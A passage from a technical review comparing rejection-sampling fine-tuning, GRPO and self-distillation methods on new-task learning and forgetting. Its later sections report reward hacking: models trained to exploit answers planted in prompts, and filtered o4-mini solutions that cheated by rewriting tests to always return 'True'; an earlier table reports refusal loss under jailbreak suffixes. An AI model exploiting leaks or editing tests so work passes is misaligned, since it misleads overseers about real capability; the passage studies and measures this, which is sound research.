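It is less clear why a GRPO-trained relative should be a better source of answers than the starting model, and no experiment here compares the two under the same settings. The closest is by Chen and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on answers generated during a GRPO run. Compared with GRPO, this produced slightly smaller gains and only slightly more forgetting.

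One plausible reason is that a trained relative of the starting model can solve problems the starting model cannot. Its answers therefore contain more of what the student has to learn, and moderate training is enough. The starting model's own correct answers come mostly from problems it could already solve, so a large gain from them requires more intensive training, which damages other abilities. This is an inference, but it would explain why single-round RFT did not reach its target at the lower learning rate.

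#### Staleness and repetition

Single-round and iterated RFT differ both in how stale the answers are and in how often the model sees each one. Evidence on repetition alone is indirect. The size of the jigsaw dataset and the number of steps imply that the 3B model made about three passes over the filtered answers. It lost little on most tests, so a few repetitions are not always harmful. In *TMS*, SFT on reference answers for MATH raised MATH accuracy by 1.2 points between steps 2,000 and 5,000, while ARC-C accuracy fell by 4.3 points.

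Resampling is a tested remedy for RFT, but it is uncertain why it works. A larger single batch of samples would help if the damage comes from training repeatedly on the same samples, but only new samples from the updated model will help if the damage comes from samples growing outdated as the model changes.

#### Which abilities the tests cover

The studies also used different tests to measure forgetting. Chen and colleagues averaged over general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and two safety tests. The text experiments by Zhang and colleagues covered only mathematics and instruction following, so they could not detect any weakening of a model's refusals. Because Chen and colleagues' tables give losses as averages, it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from safety. Running the same set of tests on models trained on each kind of stored answer would show this.

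## Experiments that replace the filter with a hint

In RFT, the model learns nothing from a prompt on which every sample fails. But many training sets already contain a good answer to each prompt. SFT trains the model to reproduce that answer word for word. The answer can also serve as a hint. One copy of the model gets the answer in its prompt, and a second copy, which gets only the question, learns to behave like the first.

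Suppose the model starts its answer to the pencil problem with "One pencil costs" and gives the next token a 0.6 probability of being "45", 0.3 of being "15" and 0.1 of being anything else. With a worked solution in its prompt, the same model might give 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. Training then raises the probability of "15" and lowers that of "45". At this token, KL(student ‖ teacher) is 1.23 nats and KL(teacher ‖ student) is 0.83 nats.

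As in on-policy distillation, the teacher doesn't have to generate any text. It scores every token of the student's text in one pass, even if the final answer is wrong. One generation per prompt can therefore be enough, and the method needs no checker. It does need a demonstration or some other useful hint. It also assumes that the teacher, which is the copy of the model given the hint, is right, so an error goes undetected if the teacher misinterprets the solution.

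### Rewriting the reference answer

An early version of the idea used whole answers as the training signal. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat each training question with its reference answer and asked it to write its own response using the reference as a guide. For mathematics, they kept the reference answer in the training set if its final number differed from the one in the model's response. They then ran ordinary SFT on the resulting data.

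This method is close to STaR's rationalization, but it applies to every question and falls back on the reference when the rewrite fails. It takes one generation per prompt, before training starts, and drops no prompts. But when the rewrite fails, probably on the hardest questions, the model still trains on text it didn't write. Yang and colleagues called the method SDFT, which is also the name of a different method from 2026.

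One of their datasets, OpenFunctions, trains a model to write function calls that carry out a user's request. The table shows results, in percent, after training on OpenFunctions.

| Test | Starting model | SFT on references | SFT on rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFunctions (new task) | 19.6 | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 29.4 | 21.5 | 29.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 13.4 | 9.8 | 15.2 |
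| Safe replies to harmful requests | 99.8 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Safe replies under a jailbreak | 88.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 66.0 | 35.5 | 67.7 |

The rewrites taught the new task slightly better and avoided nearly all the losses. But training on function calls did little harm to the model's refusals, so other datasets give a harder test of safety. After SFT on the GSM8K training set, safe replies under a jailbreak (a suffix designed to defeat refusals) fell from 88.9% to 54.8%, compared with 65.6% when the model was trained on rewrites. On Dolly, a set of general instructions written by people, the rate was 26.5% after SFT and 72.7% with rewrites. Rewriting therefore prevented about a third of the loss on GSM8K and three quarters on Dolly.

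Most of these runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. When Yang and colleagues trained all the weights on GSM8K, the share of safe replies under a jailbreak fell to 37.3% with the references and 63.5% with the rewrites. They identified safe replies by matching keywords and used a fixed set of suffixes, so these figures may not hold for other attacks.

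General knowledge scores barely changed with either kind of data. Training mostly damaged how the model replied, which fits how the two kinds of data differ, since the rewrites keep the references' content but use the model's own chatty style. When the two were mixed, scores on the other tests improved steadily as the share of rewrites rose. But the rewrites gave only partial protection. Training on a programming dataset cut the OpenFunctions score from 19.6% to 3.6% with the references and to 8.0% with the rewrites.

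### A score for every token

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced the other method called SDFT. The student writes one answer y to each prompt x, and a teacher with the demonstration c in its prompt supplies probabilities along that answer. The loss is

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_T(· | x, c, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ), averaged over answers y drawn from π.

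They derived this direction of the KL divergence from theory but found that the opposite direction, KL(teacher ‖ student), worked better in practice. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, and at each step they move 1% to 5% of the way towards the student's current weights. The student learned less from a frozen teacher, and training was unstable when the teacher used the student's current weights.

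The derivation treats the method as reinforcement learning with the reward

log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x),

the amount by which the demonstration raises the log-probability of the answer. The hint thus takes the place of the checker. For this to work, the hinted model has to solve the task while staying close to the unhinted one. Shenfeld and colleagues tested both conditions on ToolAlpaca, where a model must choose the right call to a software tool. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct solved 42% of the problems without demonstrations and all of them with one. They read 50 of the hinted model's reasoning traces and found every one valid. The hinted model was 0.68 nats from the starting model, while a model trained by SFT on the demonstrations was 1.26 nats away.

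These distances are more useful for comparing the two models than as absolute figures. By the projection lemma, if a sampled answer passes 42% of the time, no policy that always passes can be closer on average than ln(1/0.42), or 0.87 nats. The reported 0.68 is below that minimum, possibly because accuracy was measured with greedy decoding, whereas the lemma concerns sampled answers.

The retention results are strong. Each cell below gives accuracy on the new task, then the average score on six tests of common sense, knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. "SFT plus repair" adds a second stage that uses general prompts to distil the original model's behaviour back into the fine-tuned model.

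| New task | Starting model | SFT | SFT plus repair | Hinted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 / 65.5 | 66.2 / 53.4 | 66.0 / 60.2 | 70.2 / 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 / 65.5 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 70.6 / 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 / 65.5 | 35.5 / 60.2 | 35.6 / 62.6 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

After the chemistry training, SFT's IFEval score fell from 74.3% to 35.3%, which accounted for more than half of its total drop across the benchmarks. With the hinted teacher, the score fell to 66.8%. When trained on all three tasks in turn, a model with the hinted teacher kept each skill as it learned the next, while a model trained with SFT lost each skill once training on the next began.

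Training took about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the wall-clock time. Sampling several answers per prompt instead of one made almost no difference. On tool use, needing only one generation per prompt is a modest saving over RFT, which would need about 2.4 generations per kept answer at an acceptance rate of 0.42. The saving is much larger on prompts the model rarely solves.

The method relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt, which small models do poorly. On the chemistry questions, a 3B model scored lower than with SFT, a 7B model scored four points higher, and a 14B model scored seven points higher. The method also worked poorly for large changes of style, such as turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons first. The student sometimes picked up phrases that only made sense for the teacher, like "Based on the text..." when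 there was no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained the student on stored answers from the hinted teacher, using either the text alone or the teacher's token probabilities. Both versions did better than running SFT on the demonstrations, but worse than the full method. The comparison measured only accuracy on tool use, so it suggests that fresh student-written answers help the student learn the task, but not whether they help it retain prior capabilities.

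### Hints and long reasoning

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, applied the same approach to competition mathematics under the name on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). The teacher's prompt contains the reference solution and a request to solve the problem in its own way, but the teacher again only scores the student's text. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with STaR, which gives every token of a correct answer the same credit and gets no training signal from incorrect ones.

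With Qwen3 4B, OPSD matched GRPO's accuracy using 8 to 12 times fewer generated tokens. Both methods sampled the same number of answers per update, so the saving came from answer length, which the experiment capped at 1,024 tokens for OPSD and 16,384 for GRPO. OPSD can use a shorter limit because a hinted teacher can score an unfinished answer, while a checker needs a complete one.

Training with a hint can reduce the accuracy of a model that already reasons at length. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five such models with full reference solutions as hints. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions fell for all five, from 59.1% to 53.4% for Qwen3 4B and from 61.2% to 60.4% for OLMo 7B, the least affected. The trained models were at least as accurate as the originals when limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, but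 less accurate when allowed more than 30,000, where the originals perform best.

Short training answers alone don't explain why hints lower scores. A 1.7B model trained on answers of the same maximum length improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when its 8B teacher had no hint, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher's prompt included the solution. Hints that contained only the final answer did less harm than full solutions. Turning off long reasoning during training, but not during testing, left Qwen3 4B's score almost unchanged at 59.0%.

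Kaur and colleagues trace the problem to positions where a solution could go several ways, often marked by words such as "wait" or "maybe". A model with the solution in its prompt gives those words a low probability because there is little left to reconsider. In Qwen3 4B, adding a full solution to the prompt cut the median share of such positions from about 8.3% to 3.5%. The trained students then checked and backtracked less, even though they had no solution in their prompts. The filter in RFT doesn't have this bias, since it accepts a correct final result whether the answer reaches it directly or makes a mistake and later corrects it.

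In earlier work by Shenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, training OLMo 3 7B Think with hints on medical questions raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7% and shortened its answers only from 4,612 tokens to 4,180. SFT lowered accuracy to 23.5% and shortened the answers to 3,273 tokens. However, the demonstrations used as hints contained no reasoning, so they were closer to the sparse hints that Kaur and colleagues found less harmful.

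### Feedback as the hint

A hint can also come from the model's own attempts. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which the model samples a group of answers and an environment tests them. The teacher's prompt then contains the error message from a failed attempt, a different, successful attempt at the same question, or both. Like RFT, SDPO needs a checker or another source of feedback, but it needs no demonstration and also learns from failed answers.

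| Method | What it needs | Generations per prompt | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | A checker | On average 1/p per kept answer | Whole accepted answers |
| Yang and colleagues | A reference answer | One, before training | Whole rewritten answers |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | A demonstration | One per visit to the prompt | Token probabilities on the student's answer |
| OPSD | A reference solution | One per visit to the prompt | Token probabilities on the student's answer |
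| SDPO | Feedback on each attempt | A group per visit to the prompt | Token probabilities on the student's answers |

Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with something close to RFT, training Qwen3 8B on a new task, the programming-contest problems in LiveCodeBench v6. For the latter method, they sampled answers from the hinted starting model, kept the ones that passed, and ran SFT on them. This took twice as many generations as SDPO, because the student had to make an attempt before the teacher could get feedback on it.

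| Method | New task | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| SFT on the hinted teacher's successes | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 |

SFT on the filtered answers forgot the most, losing 2.1 points compared with 1.7 for GRPO and 1.1 for SDPO, but all three losses are small. The order also depends heavily on the creative writing test, where the score fell from 13.7 to 8.9 with SFT, 10.8 with GRPO and 11.1 with SDPO. Without that test, SFT and GRPO are level, and on IFEval the SFT model kept slightly more than either of the others. The experiment therefore supports SDPO mainly for what it learned, and is only weak evidence that it forgets less.

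As with demonstrations, the model must be capable enough to act as its own teacher. SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5 1.5B. SDPO also needs a stable teacher. When the teacher used the student's current weights, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 36.1% before training diverged. Accuracy was 48.8% with a frozen teacher and 49.3% with a teacher that used a moving average of the student's weights.

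### When SDPO forgets more than GRPO

SDPO did badly in a longer test in July 2026. *Denser ≠ Better* trained models on mathematics, science questions, tool use and programming, one after the other. With a frozen teacher, SDPO at first learned mathematics much better than GRPO, scoring 56.4% on AIME, a secondary-school competition, against GRPO's 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, its AIME score had fallen to 34.4%, close to the 32.7% it started from. Its tool-use score dropped to 9.9%, from 48.9% before training. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

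SDPO collapsed after the third task when the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's at each step, and its scores stayed near zero. Because the teacher's weights follow the student's, any odd pattern in the student's outputs soon appears in the teacher's targets, and training on every token of every answer then reinforces it.

*Denser ≠ Better* tested this explanation on mathematics alone by updating the teacher only every ten steps and keeping it fixed in between. Each update moved the teacher 40% of the way to the student, about as far as ten moves of 5% would. Average accuracy over five tests rose from 65.3% to 71.8%. Copying the student completely every ten steps gave 72.9%, compared with 71.9% for a frozen teacher. Keeping the teacher stable thus matters more than keeping it up to date, though a moving target can't explain the frozen teacher's poor results over four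 tasks.

The paper's other explanation builds on its proof that, among policies with a given success rate, the one nearest the starting model keeps that model's relative probabilities among right answers and among wrong ones. A hinted teacher usually changes them because it gives more probability to whatever the hint contains. *Denser ≠ Better* proves that the extra drift equals the KL divergence between the teacher's token probabilities and the nearest policy's, summed over the answer's tokens.

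On the pencil problem, the filtered distribution rarely uses the proportion method. If the reference solution uses it, a hinted teacher that is always right might use a proportion 40% of the time, division 40% and the six-plus-one method 20%. That teacher would be 2.03 nats from the starting model, compared with 1.39 for the filtered distribution. RFT with fresh samples trains toward the closer, filtered distribution, but it has to generate answers that are then discarded. The theorem gives a reason to expect more forgetting from a hint, but no estimate of how much, because drift on the new task predicts forgetting only loosely in language models.

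Part of the difference between SDPO and GRPO is that SDPO learned more. After the mathematics stage, SDPO with a frozen teacher had gained 23.7 points on AIME, and GRPO had gained 12.0. SDPO's score on logic puzzles had fallen from 81.6% to 74.5%, compared with 80.8% for GRPO, but their averages across all ten tests were almost equal. No comparison at matched accuracy is available, but it is hard to attribute the loss of four fifths of the starting ability at tool use to faster learning.

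Some of the damage can be repaired with little compute. Averaging the weights from before and after the mathematics training raised the score on logic puzzles from 74.5% to 76.4%. A variant that kept only the 16 largest directions of change in each weight matrix raised it to 79.4%, while the AIME score fell from 56.4% to 50.2%.

### Separating the ingredients

These methods differ in where the text comes from, how the teacher's weights change and which KL divergence the loss uses, so it is hard to tell which choice caused which result. In September 2026, Zuin and colleagues tested every combination of the three in 1,200 runs on Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 3 3B, with SFT on the same reference answers for comparison.

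Three of the five tasks were ordinary: tool use, chemistry, and working out positions on a grid from descriptions. The other two, arithmetic in base nine and the grid task with the compass rotated by 90 degrees, contradicted what the models had learned. If Vito is at (−2, 3) and Galen is one cell down from him, Galen is normally at (−2, 2), but with the rotated compass he is at (−3, 3). Both models began at 20% to 26% on the normal version and below 2% on the rotated one. At below 2%, RFT would need more than 50 samples per kept answer.

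A hint helps a great deal here, but some of the benefit is lost when the student writes the text. The student follows the ordinary compass, so the hinted teacher has to score text that has already gone wrong. This fits the results, in which teacher-written answers had a median advantage of 8 points on the contradictory tasks but made little or no difference on the ordinary ones.

How fast the teacher should move also depended on the task. A frozen teacher was nearly the best choice for tool use and chemistry on Qwen, but most of the learning on the other three tasks required a moving one. On Qwen, moving the teacher by up to 10% per step beat freezing it, with a median loss of less than half a point of retention. On Ministral, the benefit peaked at 5%, and moving the teacher by 25% did harm. These differences partly explain why different groups have recommended opposite settings.

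The choice of KL divergence mattered least on average. For base-nine arithmetic on Qwen, the baseline used a frozen teacher and KL(student ‖ teacher). Updating the teacher during training raised accuracy by 42.0 points and lowered retention by 0.6. Switching to KL(teacher ‖ student) instead raised accuracy by 5.8 points and lowered retention by 1.9. On Ministral, the switch did not lower retention, and it raised accuracy by 11.5 points once Zuin and colleagues had tuned the teacher's update speed for each KL direction.

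SFT reached the highest accuracy on every task except tool use and chemistry on Qwen, but it also lost 3 to 21 points of retention. Shenfeld and colleagues used those same two tasks and the same model, so their finding that a hinted teacher beats SFT on the new task doesn't seem to be general. The hinted teacher's advantage in retention held up better. Compared with SFT at the same accuracy, 17 of the 20 combinations on Qwen retained more, as did 14 of 20 on Ministral, or 11 of 20 when the learning rate was also open to choice. None of the retention tests covered safety.

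### Skipping generation

A teacher that only has to score text could score the reference answer itself. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (October 2026) calls this Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD). The teacher predicts each token of the reference answer with the full answer in its prompt. The student predicts the same tokens from the question alone, and the loss is KL(teacher ‖ student) at each position. Neither copy of the model generates text during training.

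This differs from SFT only in the targets. SFT's target puts all the probability on the reference's next word, whereas the hinted teacher also gives some to other acceptable words, such as "mass" where the reference has "weight".

The table compares the methods on tool use. Each cell gives accuracy on the new task, then the average on five general tests.

| Model | Starting model | SFT | Shenfeld et al. (2026) | GCD |
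|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 34.0 / 64.4 | 60.8 / 59.7 | 55.7 / 61.7 | 66.3 / 59.7 |
| Qwen3 4B Base | 36.1 / 62.0 | 62.9 / 57.0 | 60.8 / 60.4 | 71.1 / 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 52.6 / 66.0 | 66.0 / 64.0 | 35.1 / 66.0 | 67.0 / 64.8 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 55.7 / 63.6 | 62.9 / 60.8 | 63.9 / 59.1 | 65.0 / 61.2 |

GCD learned tool use best on all four models, but retained at most 0.8 points more than SFT. On the two smallest models, the student-written method did learn the task, and it retained 2.0 and 2.7 points more than GCD. On Qwen3 8B it retained less than GCD because its IFEval score fell sharply. Its result on Llama was below the starting model's, which suggests that the shared training settings suited it badly.

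Token probabilities in the 3B model help explain why softer targets protect so little. At positions where the hinted teacher was unsure of the reference token, the starting model put 88% of its probability on its own five leading alternatives. SFT cut that to 5%, and GCD to 10%. GCD preserves more, but it still trains the student to prefer text from another source over most of what it would otherwise have written.

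Using the reference answer does clearly help when the model's earlier training didn't cover the subject. On questions about news from after its training data ended, Qwen2.5 3B started at 1.5%. GCD raised this to 38.0% and SFT to 36.8%, while the method using student-written answers reached only 10.3%, and trying other learning rates helped little. Without the relevant facts, the student writes wrong answers, and the teacher's scores on those answers provide little useful information.

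Shenfeld and colleagues had reported the opposite for facts about 2025 natural disasters, with 89% of answers fully correct, against 80% for SFT. Their teacher's prompt contained a whole encyclopedia article as well as the answer. With the article alone, accuracy was 75%, and with the answer alone it was lower. The news questions came with only a short answer, so the amount of information in the hint probably explains part of the disagreement.

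## Comparisons with reinforcement learning on the new task

A model can keep its old abilities by barely changing, so keeping them is worth little unless it also learns the new task. RFT and GRPO can be compared on that task using the same prompts, checker and number of samples. So far GRPO has usually performed better, by a wide margin when RFT draws all its samples in advance and sometimes by very little when RFT keeps drawing new ones.

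### A counting task with equal samples

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026) makes the most controlled comparison. The answer to each problem is a single number, found by applying a few filters and transformations to a range of integers. An example problem is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square, and give the lower of the two middle values. The answer is 652.

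Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA on three sets of prompts, and measured each problem's difficulty by sampling eight answers from the starting model. The easy set has 100 problems that the model got right at least six times. The mixed set has 100 problems, split about evenly among easy, medium and hard, where hard means at most one correct answer. The curated set has the 73 problems from the mixed set with at least one right and one wrong answer, which are the ones GRPO can learn from.

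For RFT, the starting model generated 192 answers per prompt before training, and all correct answers except exact duplicates went into the training set. GRPO generated 64 new answers at each of 300 steps. With 100 prompts, both methods use 19,200 samples. Each combination had three runs with different random seeds. Chaudhry chose RFT's learning rate and number of epochs from nine options for each prompt set, while GRPO used one recipe taken largely from earlier work.

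The table shows accuracy in percent on 300 new counting problems, with greedy decoding and with sampling at temperature 1. The last column gives accuracy on GSM8K, which none of the models were trained on.

| Method and prompts | Samples | Training tokens | Greedy | Sampled | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 67.3 | 42.5 | 88.0 |
| RFT, easy | 19,200 | 47.2M | 65.9 | 53.5 | 91.9 |
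| GRPO, easy | 19,200 | 12.4M | 74.3 | 70.1 | 93.3 |
| RFT, mixed | 19,200 | 15.9M | 69.6 | 54.4 | 90.9 |
| GRPO, mixed | 19,200 | 23.0M | 78.8 | 77.1 | 92.7 |
| RFT, curated | 14,016 | 13.4M | 66.9 | 51.2 | 91.5 |
| Iterated RFT, curated | 14,016 | 16.7M | 70.1 | 58.5 | 92.1 |
| GRPO, curated | 19,200 | 20.6M | 77.8 | 76.3 | 92.9 |
| GRPO, rewarded for format only | 19,200 | 10.8M | 63.7 | 60.3 | 93.2 |

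With greedy decoding, GRPO led single-round RFT by 8.4 points on the easy prompts, 9.2 on the mixed ones and 10.9 on the curated ones. Chaudhry set the hypotheses and the test for success before any training run, but of these three comparisons, the plan covered only the curated one. The plan called for equal sample budgets, but the budgets in that comparison were unequal because RFT had only 14,016 samples, from 73 prompts with 192 answers each. The other two comparisons used equal numbers of samples, but Chaudhry added them after seeing the test results. Since all three results agree closely, neither flaw is likely to explain GRPO's lead.

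The amount of training also differed, though not always in GRPO's favour. RFT trained on nearly four times as many tokens as GRPO for the easy prompts and about a third fewer for the other two sets. It took between 1,664 and 6,920 optimizer steps, while GRPO took 300.

Single-round RFT barely changed greedy accuracy. It raised sampled accuracy by 9 to 12 points, but that whole gain could come from learning to state a final result within the length limit. In the run in the last row of the table, GRPO rewarded any answer that did this, right or wrong, and sampled accuracy rose by 18 points.

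GRPO's advantage came mostly from the hard problems. The starting model solved 29% of the hard test problems, the RFT models solved 23% to 30%, and the GRPO model trained on mixed prompts solved 58%.

#### Answers cut off by the length limit

Chaudhry counted any answer that reached 4,352 tokens as wrong. GRPO's models wrote longer answers and hit this limit more often. After training on mixed prompts, they hit it on 8.7% of the test, compared with 2.0% for RFT. Every GRPO run on the mixed and curated prompts exceeded the 5% level at which the plan required a warning. But the limit lowers GRPO's scores more than RFT's. Even if every cut-off RFT answer had been right and every cut-off GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points.

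On a second, harder test, with wider ranges and more steps per problem, the GRPO models reached the length limit on 20% to 55% of the problems, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those scores. In an exploratory rerun with twice that limit, GRPO's lead on the curated prompts grew to 15.0 points on the main test and 11.5 on the harder one.

#### The GSM8K scores

GSM8K is the only test outside the counting task. Scores rose by 3 to 4 points with single-round RFT and about 5 with GRPO, so neither method shows forgetting. This is weak evidence of retention, because GSM8K, like the counting task, is arithmetic stated in words, and the format-only reward raised the score as much as real training did. None of the tests covered an ability that counting practice might plausibly damage.

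### How often the model draws new samples

Chaudhry also ran iterated RFT on the curated prompts, in three rounds of 64 samples per prompt, and recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. Fresher samples may not account for the whole gain, because iterated RFT also took more steps and trained on more accepted answers. The gain is also not much larger than 2.3 points, which is how much scores could shift when Chaudhry evaluated the same model on a different machine.

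Xiong and colleagues found a much smaller gap in mathematics. Their version of RAFT takes 1,024 prompts at a time, samples four answers to each from the current model, trains on the correct ones, and moves on to new prompts. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on three tests from 23.6% to 52.3%, while GRPO reached 56.3%.

A variant, RAFT++, nearly closed the gap, reaching 56.1%. It corrects for changes in the model during training on a batch. It multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it, and a clipping rule stops the update once that ratio grows too large. Without clipping, the correction did worse than plain RAFT.

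| Version of RFT | When it samples | GRPO's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry, single-round | Once | 10.9 |
| Chaudhry, iterated | Three times | 7.7 |
| RAFT | Every iteration | 4.0 (Qwen), 2.5 (Llama 3.2 3B) |
| RAFT++ | Every iteration | 0.2 (Qwen), 0.8 (Llama 3.2 3B) |

The order fits the idea that fresh samples matter most, but the two studies differ in many other ways. Xiong and colleagues drew on about 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry had at most 100. One hundred of their iterations use about 410,000 samples, more than twenty times Chaudhry's entire sample budget. Running RFT on the counting task with new samples at every step would test the idea directly, but nobody has done this.

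Fresh samples aren't always enough to learn the new task well, either. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, REINFORCE sampled from the current model throughout but often learned far less than GRPO.

### What failed answers teach

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed down after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues link the slowdown to the entropy of the model's choices. Training only on successes made entropy fall quickly, and a model with low entropy rarely tries a different approach. When they loosened the clipping rule for tokens whose probability was rising, entropy stayed higher, and so did accuracy late in training.

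*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports the same pattern. Training only on successes quickly reduced entropy and shortened the answers, while training only on failures kept entropy higher and made the answers longer.

Discarding failures matters most on hard problems because most answers to them are failures. Suppose a model samples eight answers to each of two problems and gets one right on the hard problem and seven right on the easy one. RFT without a cap adds one text to the training set for the hard problem and seven for the easy one. GRPO gives the success on the hard problem a weight of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. On the easy problem, each success gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. The successes therefore have a total weight of 2.65 on each problem under GRPO, while under RFT those on the easy problem have seven times the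 weight of those on the hard one. In Chaudhry's mixed set, a third of the prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted answers.

Some of that imbalance comes from how a trainer spreads samples across prompts. A cap would reduce it, but can't replace what the model learns from failures. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer makes other answers more likely, mostly those that were already fairly likely. If the model keeps answering 315 to the pencil problem, penalizing that answer can help all three correct methods, whereas imitating one correct solution mainly helps the method it uses.

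In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), models trained only to avoid their own wrong answers improved at both small and large numbers of attempts, and often matched or beat GRPO. *Rethinking Sample Polarity* found that this did not hold for every model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on failures alone only matched a standard reinforcement-learning method at 32 attempts.

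This need not conflict with the earlier result that, at the first step, accepted and rejected answers give the same expected update up to scale, because that result describes an average over unlimited samples. With eight samples and one success, the details of one text dominate the update from the success alone.

Training on wrong answers can also hurt performance. Xiong and colleagues tried plain REINFORCE with a reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and on Llama 3.2 3B it did worse than RAFT++ (24.2% against 27.6%). The main cause was prompts on which every answer was wrong, where the update pushes the model away from its answers without a correct one to move towards. Dropping the prompts with all wrong or all right answers raised the score to 28.5%, level with GRPO. GRPO ignores such prompts automatically, because every answer's reward equals the group's average. So under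 GRPO, as under RFT, the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

Some failed answers are also worth imitating in part. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 19,000 wrong answers from an open dataset of long reasoning, and separately on 19,000 right answers to the same prompts. The model trained on wrong answers scored 5% to 10% lower, but still far above the standard instruction-tuned version on a competition test. The wrong answers often contained sound steps and useful habits such as reconsidering an approach. Qwen did not write these answers, so the result is weaker evidence about RFT than about what failed answers contain.

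### Right answers from bad reasoning

A checker that tests only the final answer also accepts some answers it should reject. Zelikman and colleagues warned that questions with two choices yield many poor explanations, because a guess is right half the time. Suppose a model can work out 20% of such questions and guesses on the rest. Correct guesses then make up 40% of all answers, so two thirds of the accepted answers come from guessing. With five choices the share is 44%, and when the answer can be any integer it is close to zero.

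Drawing more samples does not help, and on hard questions it can make the data worse. If a model reasons its way to the answer of a five-choice question 1% of the time and otherwise guesses, about 95% of its accepted answers are lucky guesses. Zelikman and colleagues tried to solve more training problems by sampling at higher temperatures, but this produced more correct answers from incorrect reasoning, and the models trained on them were worse. In arithmetic, the written working gradually became meaningless.

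In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of selecting a model's correct answers for RFT on multiple-choice logic questions. The partly trained model started at 45.6% accuracy. RFT raised this to 48.3% when the correct answers were chosen at random, and to 53.5% when they were chosen because they seemed to rest on real reasoning.

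To find the sound answers, they calculated the gradient each answer would produce in training, compressed it into a short vector, and sorted the vectors into two clusters. A strong language model then inspected 16 examples from each cluster to decide which cluster held the guesses. The method needs very little labelling, but it requires an extra pass over every sample.

Open-ended answers reduce guessing but don't guarantee sound reasoning. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) studied a 7B model fine-tuned on filtered solutions with correct numerical answers. They took 195 hard problems that the model had answered correctly at least once, picked one solution with the correct answer for each, and asked GPT-5.4 whether the given premises supported the reasoning. It approved 12, rejected 181 and was unsure about 2. A second model or a human reviewer agreed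 with 53 of the 54 verdicts they checked. These problems are unusually hard, so the approval rate would be higher on easier ones, but an answer-matching filter would have accepted all 195 solutions.

Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because it uses the same checker. GRPO rewards a lucky guess exactly as it rewards a proof.

### Filtered data that teach cheating

Bad reasoning is a bigger problem when it always leads to the correct answer. Wang and colleagues planted the correct answer in each mathematics prompt, disguised as a problem number, and planted similar hints in programming prompts. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct with reinforcement learning until it began to use the planted information. Then they sampled from that checkpoint, kept the correct answers and fine-tuned on a subset of them.

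True accuracy in the table counts only answers that stay correct when the planted hint is wrong. The last column shows how well the model does on programming when the leak is available.

| Training | Mathematics, true accuracy | Programming, true accuracy | Programming with the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before RFT | 30.5 | 19.6 | 49.5 |
| RFT, random correct answers | 32.0 | 15.9 | 54.6 |
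| RFT, suspected exploits removed | 37.1 | 23.3 | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning continued | 5.7 | 16.2 | 81.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, no leak | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |

On programming, RFT made the model worse at the real task and better at exploiting the leak, even though every training answer had passed the check. Continued reinforcement learning was far more damaging in mathematics, where true accuracy fell to 5.7%. It kept rewarding the exploit as it spread, while single-round RFT could copy the exploit only as often as it appeared in one set of samples. Drawing fresh samples often helps when the reward is sound, but could remove this limit when the reward is flawed.

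A small amount of cheating in filtered data can go unnoticed until later. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one Python file and its test in another, and allowed them to edit both. They collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those cheated, for example by rewriting the test to always return "True".

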